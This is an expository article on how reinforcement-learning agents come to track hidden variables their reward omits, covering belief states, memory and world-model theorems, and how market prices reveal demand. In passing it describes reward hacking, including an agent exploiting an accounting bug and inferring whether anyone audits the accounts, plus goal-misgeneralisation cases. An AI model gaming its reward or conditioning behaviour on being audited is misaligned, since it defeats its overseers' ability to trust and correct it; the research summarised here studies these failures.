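# How reinforcement-learning agents learn and use hidden variables that their reward never mentions

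## What the agent is paid for, what it sees and what stays hidden

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program is called the agent, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an input, called an observation, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the training process uses a number, called the reward, to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to it. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has received so far into an action, and in current systems this is usually a neural network.

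An agent rewarded for only one thing, such as money, may learn to track other things because doing so increases its reward. Some of these may not appear in its inputs. Suppose a company owns a large battery on an electricity grid and leaves the trading to an agent. Every hour the agent can buy electricity and store it, sell what it has stored, or wait. It observes only the current price, and its reward is the cash received during the hour minus the cash spent. The price depends on demand, which is the amount of electricity that homes and factories are drawing. The agent can't observe demand directly, and the reward formula has no term for it, but a series of prices gives evidence about it.

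Training aims at more than the next hour's cash. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. As long as prices stay above zero, a battery agent would then sell its initial charge and never buy more, because buying costs money now and only a later sale brings it back. Demand matters to the agent through the later terms of the sum, because it bears on future prices.

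### What a single observation leaves out

In the simplest version of the theory, the agent sees the whole state of the environment at every step, meaning everything about the present that affects what happens next. When it sees only part of the state, or sees it through noise, the problem is partially observable. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the difficulty with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A policy that reacted only to the latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing actions partly at random helps a little, because the robot then has a chance of doing the right thing in each of those places, but it needs memory to act really well.

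The agent needs to remember the history, which is all observations and actions up to the present step. The history includes actions because observations alone may not be enough. For example, the battery agent can't tell from prices how full the battery is, but it can work this out from its starting charge and its past purchases and sales. It can't determine the level of demand exactly from past prices, which only make some levels more probable than others.

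The belief state is the probability of each possible state of the environment, given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how it changes with a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and it tries to step east. Each attempt moves it east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, unless a wall at either end blocks it and it stays where it is. If it hasn't seen the goal after one attempt, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still hasn't seen the goal after a second attempt, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's observation was the same each time, but the fourth cell became more likely because a robot that started west of the goal would probably have reached it by now.

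A hidden variable is a fact about the environment that no single input shows directly but that the inputs carry evidence about. Demand and the robot's position are both hidden variables. The colour of the power station's front door is not one, because no series of prices, however long, carries evidence about it.

Once the agent has the correct belief state, knowing more of the history would not raise its expected reward. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) notes that the reward plays no part in calculating the belief. The calculation needs only how the environment changes and how states produce observations. Suppose two battery agents have seen the same prices and made the same trades, but one earns cash and the other earns points for cutting carbon emissions. If both calculate correctly, they hold the same belief about demand. (When an agent also receives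 its past rewards as inputs, those can be evidence too, but the battery agent's cash adds no information beyond the price and its own trades.) The reward determines which parts of the belief are useful. A variable is control-relevant when its value changes which action is best, and an agent can remain vague about everything else without losing reward.

Hardly any real system calculates a belief state exactly, because doing so takes far too much computation. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a policy that compresses the history into a learned vector, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The vector isn't explicitly trained to hold probabilities, but in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found that it came to resemble a belief state for variables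 relevant to control, and did so less and less for irrelevant ones.

### What the reward leaves out

An unrewarded variable is one that does not appear in the formula for the reward, whether or not it is hidden. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, so a feature nobody thought to include effectively has a weight of zero. They write that reinforcement-learning agents are "indifferent to anything left out inadvertently". In their example, a household robot must reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. The reward has a positive weight on the door and none on broken vases. In their simulated room, a robot following the policy that maximised this reward walked over the vase.

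The agent can see the vase, but its reward doesn't depend on it. In a puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues, the reward depends directly on something the agent can't see, which is the location of a tiger behind one of two closed doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. In the battery example, demand is both hidden from the agent and absent from its reward.

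"Indifferent" describes only what the agent optimises. If two futures bring the same reward, the fate of the vase does not make one better than the other. The agent may still have information about the vase and take it into account when it acts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a maze game in which the agent earns reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys, but needs a key to open a chest. A policy that ignored keys would open chests only when it happened to stumble on a key first. A variable with zero weight in the reward can therefore still be very useful to the agent, either as a means to reward, like the keys, or as a guide to what will happen next, like demand.

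The word "optimises" also needs care, because an agent trained with reward need not have reward as its goal, as Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues. During training, reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens computations that recognise trash and move it, and none of these has to represent the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, and does not expect training to produce one by default. The argument is about methods that adjust the policy directly from reward, without a learned model of the environment. One early critic, replying under the essay, agreed that learned policies are probably not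 purely optimising anything, but doubted that they depart from pure optimisation in the particular ways Turner describes.

This dispute matters less for hidden variables than one might think. If a computation that tracks demand leads to better trades, training will tend to strengthen it, whether the finished agent pursues cash, a full battery by early evening, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. The phrase "is paid in cash" describes how the agent is trained.

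### Representing, using and steering

An engineer who reports that the battery agent "has learned about demand" could mean that the agent represents demand. That is, someone could work out the level of demand from the network's internal activity, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. The network may contain this information without it affecting what the agent does.

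Or the engineer may mean that the agent uses information about demand to choose its trades. If so, changing the internal activity that encodes demand, without changing the prices, would change the trades.

The strongest reading is that the agent steers demand, meaning that its behaviour makes demand higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. This is a claim about the world outside the network, and it can be true even if the network has no representation of demand, just as a robot that crushes a vase may have no internal representation of vases. Conversely, an agent controlling a small battery could trade on excellent estimates of demand without changing demand.

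In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated forest and rewarded it for chopping trees. The reward did not include the number of trees still standing, although new trees grew faster when more were standing. At first the agent chopped rarely and at random, and about ten trees usually stood. As it became competent, it kept chopping even when only one to three were left. In most copies of the environment it cut down every tree, and reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop readily when there were seven or more trees, but to seek them out hardly more than a random policy would when there were six or fewer. The number of trees then usually stayed between six and nine.

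The agent influenced the number of trees both when it destroyed the forest and when it sustained it, in opposite directions but under the same reward. Its restraint is good evidence that it used the tree count, because the final policy treats six trees and seven trees differently. We have to infer what the network represented from its behaviour, which is safe here because the trees were in full view. The inference is much shakier for a hidden variable, because an agent may respond to a pattern in its inputs that merely correlates with the variable.

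### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and latent learning

In reward hacking, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, the reward has a flaw, and the agent earns it in a way its designers did not foresee. For example, an agent would be reward hacking if a bug in the accounts credited every sale twice and it bought and sold all day to profit from the bug. An agent that infers demand to trade better is not reward hacking, because it earns the cash its operator meant it to earn. But an agent could also infer a hidden variable to help it hack the reward, such as whether anybody is auditing the accounts.

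In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with reward during training. This can happen even when the reward has no flaw. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. By contrast, an agent can track demand without any change of situation, and doing so increases its reward during training.

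Still, an agent can come to pursue a variable that is useful but unrewarded. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned no reward.

In psychology experiments on latent learning, Hugh Blodgett in 1929, and later Edward Tolman, let rats explore mazes that contained no food. The rats' performance improved abruptly once food appeared, so they must have learned the layout beforehand, without reward. In the battery example, reward does drive the learning, but the reward formula doesn't include what the agent learns.

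Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, tested whether language models show latent learning as rats do. They first trained the models on the models' own answers, without checking whether those answers were right, and then introduced rewards. In one model with eight billion parameters, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 during the unrewarded phase. The lasting advantage was small. Across six models, the final averages were 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than with rewards from the start.

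## Why maximising reward can require tracking a hidden variable

In decision theory, the value of information measures how much an agent gains by knowing something before it acts. For a variable X it is

value of information = E[max over a of E(r | a, X)] − max over a of E(r | a)

Here a is an action, r is the return that follows it, and E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term, the agent learns X and then picks the best action for that value. In the second, it has to pick an action without knowing X.

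Suppose the battery holds one unit of electricity, which the agent can sell now for 50 or keep for an hour and then sell. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and the price in an hour will be 80 if it is high and 30 if it is low. Without discounting, an agent that doesn't know demand should wait, because waiting brings 55 on average. An agent that knows demand waits when it is high and sells at once when it is low, which brings 65 on average, so knowing demand is worth 10.

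Now suppose the price after low demand would be 55 instead of 30. Demand still changes what the agent earns by waiting, but waiting is best either way, so knowing demand doesn't increase the agent's reward. The same holds whenever one action is best for every value of X. An agent can pick that action whether or not it knows X, so the two terms of the formula are equal. A variable can therefore have a large effect on reward without being control-relevant.

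An agent usually gets evidence about a hidden variable rather than its exact value. At the original prices, an agent might have a demand forecast that is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of high demand, waiting brings 70 on average. After a forecast of low demand, waiting brings 40, so the agent sells for 50. The agent therefore averages 60, which is 5 more than it would without the forecast. A forecast that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because even after it predicts low demand, waiting brings 50 on average, the same as selling. The agent should wait whenever the probability of high demand is above 0.4, so evidence raises its average reward only if it can move the probability across that threshold.

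### Why the belief state is sufficient but not necessary

An agent that keeps a belief state has to update it after every action and observation. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × [sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by P(o | s′) gives more weight to the states that tend to produce this observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

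The rule accounts for the second step of Kaelbling and colleagues' robot, when its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells went from 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can now be in the second cell only if it came from the first, which has probability 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. It can be in the fourth only if it was already there and the wall stopped it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The first cell gets 0.055, from slips to the west, and the goal gets the remaining 0.45. Because the robot doesn't see the goal, that 0.45 is removed, and dividing the other probabilities by 0.55 gives the new ones.

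An agent can choose the best action from its belief state alone, because the future rewards from a plan depend on the past only through the current state. The plan's expected return is therefore the average of its expected returns from each possible state, weighted by the probability that the belief state gives to each. If two histories lead to the same belief state, every plan has the same expected return after both, so the same plan is best.

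This also works when the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a joint belief over the current state and which version of the environment it is in. With a finite number of steps to go, the best achievable return is still a piecewise linear and convex function of that belief. In the battery example, if p is the probability of high demand, selling brings 50 whatever p is, and waiting brings 30 + 50p. The best return is the higher of these two lines, with a kink where they cross at p = 0.4.

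*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats learned memory as an approximation to the belief state, and calls memory "a theoretical necessity, not merely an engineering convenience". But as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the classical results show that a belief state is sufficient for acting optimally, and leave open whether an agent needs one. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot, for example, sees the same thing everywhere until it reaches the goal, so its best strategy is to follow a fixed list of moves, which only requires counting its steps. An observer could use that count to calculate the robot's belief state, but the robot can act optimally without calculating it.

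### When the same observation calls for different actions

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that some memory of a hidden condition is necessary. Suppose evening demand on an electricity grid jumps on surge days and falls on calm days. At ten in the morning on both kinds of day, the battery is full and the price is 50. The agent should hold on surge days and sell on calm days. To do both, it has to remember something about the earlier prices.

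Yamin and colleagues call two hidden conditions control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal the agent might have and in every state it might observe. An agent doesn't need to remember which of two control-equivalent conditions it is in. It doesn't always need to distinguish other conditions either, because their sets of near-optimal actions may overlap. For example, if holding and selling were equally good on calm days, an agent could hold every day without remembering the morning.

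The theorem therefore assumes that the good actions in one condition are all bad in the other. In each condition, every good action must beat every bad one by at least a value gap g. Any sufficiently good policy must also reach the shared observed state, which Yamin and colleagues call the bottleneck, with probability at least ρ at step t. The agent's return in each condition must fall short of the best possible return in that condition by no more than ε. Finally, the agent acts through its memory, so the same memory and the same goal always give the same action probabilities. Then

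difference between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε ÷ (ρ × γᵗ × g)

with one η for each condition. The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

The proof first bounds the loss from a mistake. An agent that picks a bad action at the bottleneck loses at least g compared with one that behaves identically until then and picks a good action. Discounting back to the start of the day multiplies this loss by γᵗ. If the agent picks a bad action there with probability w, its total loss is at least ργᵗgw. The total can't exceed ε, so w is at most η. The agent therefore holds with probability at least 1 − η₁ on surge days and at most η₂ on calm days, when holding is a mistake. The same rule turns memory into action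 on both kinds of day, so the difference in behaviour must come from a difference in memory that is at least as large.

Suppose ρ is 0.9, γ is 0.95, t is 10 on both kinds of day, g is 1 and ε is 0.05. Then γᵗ is 0.599, and η is 0.05 ÷ 0.539, or 0.093. The memory distributions differ by at least 1 − 0.186, or about 0.81. If both kinds of day were equally common, someone who saw only the agent's memory at the bottleneck could in principle identify the kind of day correctly at least 90% of the time. The bound weakens quickly for later decisions, because distant mistakes barely reduce the discounted return. It falls to 0.14 for a decision at step 40 and to zero at step 50.

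The theorem holds for any way of turning a history into a memory, so it reveals little about what the memory looks like. The agent might store the price at six in the morning, or a single bit that means "hold at ten". Either would separate the two kinds of day without being an estimate of demand. The theorem does show that a near-optimal agent represents and uses something that correlates with the hidden condition, but it doesn't show whether the agent steers demand.

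Near-optimality is a demanding assumption here, because the standard for each condition is the best an agent could do if it knew that condition from the start. If morning prices were the same on both kinds of day, no agent could use memory to tell them apart, so none could meet the standard. The theorem requires ε to be below ½ργᵗg, which is 0.27 with these numbers and is also the least an agent can lose by tossing a coin at the bottleneck. In ForkWorld, the maze that Yamin and colleagues built to test their theory, the "up" and "down" controls are sometimes swapped, and the corridor to the fork gives no clue about whether they have been. No agent can be near-optimal in the theorem's sense when it first reaches the fork, because it has to try one arm and see which way it goes.

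Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of at least 0.8 after one and at most 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it makes the same bet, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at least 37.5%, averaged over the two histories. An agent whose average shortfall across all tests is under 3.75% can therefore confuse such histories in at most a tenth of the test cases.

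### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The memory theorems require an agent to make certain distinctions, which can be very coarse. A battery agent whose only decision is whether to sell at 50 needs to know just whether p, the probability of high demand, is above 0.4. But suppose a buyer makes it a series of private offers that carry no evidence about demand. The agent should accept anything above 30 + 50p, so if it turns down 59 and accepts 61, it is acting as if p were about 0.6. Nayebi proves more generally that when an agent does well on bets against many different thresholds, an observer can closely approximate the true probabilities from its choices.

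Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, also look for the points where an agent's decision switches. Their agent makes one decision, knowing what change has been made to its environment, and must do well across a wide range of changes, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding noise to it. They prove that the agent's choices across all these changes determine an approximate causal model, a network that shows which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The model covers every variable that causally affects the agent's utility (the quantity it maximises), including variables it can't observe. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, and if the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

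An experimenter can extract the model by choosing between two changes at random, varying the odds, and noting where the agent's best decision flips. Suppose the experimenter forces demand to be high with probability q and low otherwise, and the battery agent switches from selling to waiting at q = 0.4. The current price then lies 40% of the way from the average future price under low demand to the average under high demand. With enough of these switching points, the experimenter can work out the whole network.

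Few agents meet the conditions for this strong conclusion. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out most reinforcement learning. Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the approach in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The proof also covers only "almost all" environments, with exceptions for finely balanced cases. For example, a variable may change how widely another one varies without changing its average. If only the average matters for the decision, the first variable has no effect on the agent's choices.

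Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the environment and vary the agent's goals instead. Their agent sees the full state and can pursue goals made up of a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. From the policy alone, they estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

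√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. Even if δ is 0.9, it is within about 0.22.

The extraction procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door 20 times, shutting it again whenever it opens. If the robot first moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it first moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The experimenter raises r one step at a time and watches the first move. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the chance of at most 5 openings is 0.42 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.61, so an optimal robot switches from right to left at r = 6. The experimenter can then infer that each push works with a probability of roughly 0.29 to 0.33.

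Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered model's average error still shrank as the agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst-case error.

The theorem doesn't apply to purely short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its very next action must achieve, its policy doesn't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether that action works 60% or 99% of the time. Short-sighted agents can still need to track hidden variables. In the puzzle with the tiger behind one of two doors, an agent that cares only about its next reward has to use whatever evidence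 it has about the tiger's location, though it has no reason to give up reward now for better evidence later.

An agent "contains" a model in this sense if someone with the right procedure can extract the model from its policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would also contain a model. The procedure wouldn't work on an agent like the battery trader. That agent has learned to maximise cash and takes no other goals as input, so the experimenter can't offer it the either-or choices.

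Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about variables it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to partially observable environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The goals refer to the real hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. He also warns that the result may fail if the agent is penalised for taking longer.

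Both caveats apply to the battery agent, because its reward depends on prices and trades that it observes, and it discounts later cash. This theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to learn about demand. The memory theorems do give a reason, because earlier prices carry evidence about demand and the best trade depends on demand.

### Models of part of the world

Any fixed failure rate becomes very hard to maintain as goals get longer. An agent that is 1% less likely than an optimal agent to achieve each of 500 sub-goals will complete the whole sequence less than 1% as often. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any suboptimal deterministic policy that reacts only to the current state will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently long goal. They conclude that expecting one guarantee to cover everything an agent does is unrealistic.

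They offer guarantees for one transition at a time instead. If an agent does well on goals whose difficulty depends only on a particular transition, an experimenter can infer the probability of that transition from the agent's choices, however badly it does elsewhere. The error bound is also tighter. In one test with goals of depth 100, it was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. But to decide which transitions qualify, the experimenter must already know their true probabilities or have good estimates from a simulator or logged data.

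Lu and colleagues show that behaviour can be misleading about transitions that don't qualify. If an agent does poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent found near-optimal routes when they put a key and a door at transitions that had qualified, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent planned its routes with an explicit model built from random walks, so the experiment tests the certification method and gives no evidence about whether reward alone would produce such a model.

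Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent which can reliably carry out basic skills across many tasks must have a predictive model of the states and actions those skills involve. A robot that can pick up blocks has to predict what happens when it closes its gripper next to a block, but its model need not cover the rest of the room.

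### Variables that an agent can afford to ignore

A near-optimal agent can ignore a control-relevant variable if the variable has little enough effect on reward. In the example of surge and calm days, if the right trade at ten o'clock were worth only 0.1 more than the wrong one, instead of 1, and the other numbers stayed the same, η would rise to 0.93 and the bound would fall to zero. The agent could then treat both kinds of day alike and still be within 0.05 of the best possible return. Real agents fall short of optimal by unknown and sometimes large amounts, so the theorems apply most reliably to variables that affect reward a lot.

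The theorems don't show that an agent must track differences that don't affect its best action. High demand might come from air conditioners on one day and from factories on another, and prices might even carry evidence about which. If the same trades are best on both days, the two conditions are control-equivalent, and an optimal agent can treat them as one. The theorems also don't rule out that the agent tracks the difference anyway. To show that two agents' memories make exactly the same distinctions, Nayebi has to add the assumption that neither memory keeps more than the agent needs for its decisions, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

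All of these theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and none of them shows that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt say of their own result that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but if its training data are compatible with several models, the agent can't learn which one is right, however strong the incentive.

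## How a price reveals demand that nobody observes

How much an agent can learn about demand from prices depends on how the market sets them. In the simplest model, the price settles where the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. Suppose buyers want d − bP units of electricity at price P, and power stations offer s + cP. Here d is the level of demand, s is the level of supply, and b and c measure how strongly each side responds to the price. Setting the two amounts equal gives

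P = (d − s) ÷ (b + c)

If b + c is 10, d is 900 and s is 300, the price is 60. It falls to 40 if either demand drops by 200 or new wind farms add 200 to supply. A trader who knows b and c but sees only the price learns the difference between d and s, which is some evidence about each.

The price can reflect d without anyone knowing d. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A factory manager knows about tonight's extra shift, and a family knows that its house is cold. Each buys accordingly, and the price responds to the total. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, a higher price is enough to make its users economise. They don't need to know whether somebody found a new use for tin or a source of supply disappeared.

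The battery agent needs more information than Hayek's tin users, because its best trade depends on later prices, and those can depend on what caused the current price. If the price is 60 because a power station has failed for an hour, the agent should sell. If it is 60 because a cold evening has begun and demand is still climbing, the agent may do better to hold.

### One price, two histories

Suppose demand is either high or low. The price averages 60 when demand is high and 40 when it is low, and brief disturbances add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Demand stays at the same level from one hour to the next with probability 0.9. The agent's only reward is cash. The battery is half full, so the agent can buy or sell a unit, and its trades are too small to move the price.

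The agent starts with even odds of high and low demand, and the first price is 60. With this much noise, a price P is e^((P − 50)/5) times as likely under high demand as under low demand. For a price of 60 the ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the probability of high demand rises to 0.881. Demand may change before the next hour, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805. The second price, 50, is equally likely under both levels of demand, so the probability stays at 0.805. Another possible change lowers it to 0.744 for the third hour, so the expected price is 0.744 × 60 + 0.256 × 40, or about 54.9.

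If the first price had been 40, the same steps would give an expected price of 45.1:

| | First price 60 | First price 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high demand after the first price | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Probability after the second price, 50 | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Probability for the third hour | 0.744 | 0.256 |
| Expected third price | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| Best trade at 50 | buy | sell |

Suppose the agent in the right-hand column sells a unit at 50 and buys it back an hour later. The battery is then as full as if the agent had waited, and the agent has 4.9 more in cash on average. Selling is therefore better than waiting, whatever the agent plans to do afterwards. In the left-hand column, buying is better than waiting for the same reason, if the battery wastes no energy and discounting is slight. An agent that saw only the current price of 50 would expect the next price to be 50 too, and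 would have no reason to prefer either trade.

The first price also affects the first trade, but in the opposite direction from its effect on the next trade. When the first price is 60, the agent should sell because it expects the next price to be about 56.1. If the price then falls to 50, the earlier price of 60 becomes a reason to buy.

Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, set up a more general version. Their trader deals in something whose price keeps drifting back towards a hidden level, and the level itself jumps between several values. Over a short time Δt,

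expected price change ≈ κ × Δt × (estimated level − current price)

where κ is the speed of the drift. The reward is the profit from price changes minus a fee for each unit traded. The hidden level doesn't appear in the reward, but the best trade depends on the trader's estimate of it. A trader can calculate the estimate exactly by updating a belief state, but only if it knows the possible levels, how often they change and how noisy the price is. Macrì and colleagues consider that often unrealistic. In the battery example, an agent would have to learn the 60, the 40, the 10 and the 0.9 from experience, or find some rule that works without them.

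A rule that only weights recent prices can lead to the same trade. The best such rule for the last two prices starts at 50, adds 0.32 times the latest price's difference from 50, and adds 0.19 times the previous price's difference from 50. After prices of 60 and then 50, it forecasts 51.9. This is well short of 54.9 because the rule treats a price of 50 as a sign of middling demand, and demand in this market is never middling. But 51.9 still favours buying, so someone who saw only that trade couldn't tell whether the agent had calculated the probability of high demand or taken a weighted average of prices.

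### How much of what traders know reaches the price

In a real market, the price also reflects what other traders expect, because those who expect a higher price buy now. An outsider may therefore be able to learn from the price what the other traders know.

In 1976, Sanford Grossman analysed how prices reveal information in a stock market without noise. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, summarise his result as showing that the equilibrium price combines the traders' information and reveals it perfectly. Suppose a hundred traders each have an independent forecast with a standard error of 10. The average of their forecasts has a standard error of 1, so if the price reveals that average, every trader should rely on the price rather than their own forecast. But then nobody has a reason to pay for a forecast, and if nobody pays, the price has no information to reveal. Grossman concluded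 that when information is costly, prices must contain noise. Some traders will then want to know why a price is unusually high. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, quotes Grossman as saying, "It is not enough for traders to observe only prices."

Four years later, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, calculated how much a noisy price reveals. The return on their asset is θ + ε. Some traders pay to learn θ, nobody can learn ε in advance, and the remaining traders see only the price. The supply of the asset, x, varies at random. A high price could mean that informed traders have good news about θ or that supply is low, and the uninformed traders can't tell which. They learn exactly as much from the price as they would from

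w = θ − (aσ² ÷ f) × (x − average x)

Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and f is the fraction of traders who are informed. The second term is the noise, which shrinks as f grows because the informed traders' purchases then have more influence on the price. If aσ² is 1 and both θ and x have a variance of 1, the price accounts for 50% of the variance of θ when everyone is informed, 20% when half are, and about 1% when a tenth are.

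In the model, a more erratic supply leaves the price just as informative about θ, as long as some traders remain uninformed. If f, the share of informed traders, were fixed, the extra noise would make the price less informative. But noise also makes it more profitable to be informed, so more traders pay for information, and f rises just enough to cancel the extra noise. If the standard deviation of supply doubles, so does f.

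The uninformed traders learn how prices relate to returns without having to see θ, by observing many prices and the return that followed each one. The battery agent can learn about its market in a similar way, by observing prices and the prices that follow.

In Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, the people who set prices make the inference. One insider knows the true value v of an asset, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the order flow, which is the total of everyone's net purchases, and they set the price equal to the expected value of the asset given that total. In the one-round version of the model,

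insider's order = (σᵤ ÷ σᵥ) × (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + λ × order flow, where λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ)

Here p₀ is the starting price, and σᵥ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the asset's value and of noise trading. Let σᵥ be 10 and σᵤ be 100. If the asset is worth 10 more than the starting price, the insider buys 100 units. If the noise traders' orders cancel each other out, the price rises by 5. If the noise traders sell 100 units, the price doesn't move, and the insider's information stays hidden.

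One round of trading halves the market makers' uncertainty about v, measured as variance. Doubling the noise trading doesn't change that, because the insider also doubles its order. When trading is continuous, all of the insider's information is in the price by the end.

Kyle's insider can also work out what the noise traders did. If the price rose by 5, the order flow was 100, so an insider who bought 60 knows that the noise traders bought 40. A battery agent large enough to move prices would similarly have to account for its own trades. Otherwise it could mistake a price rise caused by its own heavy buying for a sign of high demand. In Kyle's model, the insider's orders change the price but not v, so an agent can move a price without changing the hidden variable behind it.

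### When prices cannot reveal demand

Too much noise makes past prices almost useless. If the standard deviation in the battery example were 20 instead of 10, a first price of 60 would raise the probability of high demand only to 0.62, and the expected price after a second price of 50 would be 51.6. With a standard deviation of 40, the figures would be 0.53 and 50.4. If storing and reselling a unit cost 2 in fees and lost energy, buying at 50 to sell an hour later would no longer be profitable on average in either case. A longer price history helps only to a limited extent, because demand may have changed since the older prices. An old price's contribution to the forecast shrinks by at least a fifth each hour, in addition to any effect of newer prices.

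 If the price stays at 50, for example, the forecast falls from 54.9 to 53.9 an hour later and then to 53.1.

Changes in supply can also produce the same prices as changes in demand. Suppose demand never changed, and a large power station switched between running and standing idle, with the same effect on prices and the same 0.9 probability of staying in its current state. Every series of prices would then be as likely as in the original example, so no price history, however long, could show whether supply or demand was changing. Economists call this an identification problem. It doesn't reduce a cash-maximising agent's earnings here, because future prices are equally likely under both explanations and the best trades are the same. But it makes it harder to tell what the agent has learned, because a probe trained on data in which only demand varied might seem to read demand from the network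 when the network actually tracks whatever keeps prices high.

If outages are brief and high demand tends to last, past prices help the agent tell them apart. In the battery example, a second consecutive price of 60 raises the probability of high demand from 0.88 to 0.97. The agent may still have to trade before it has seen enough prices to tell the difference. An input related to only one of the causes, such as a notice that a power station has failed, would help it sooner.

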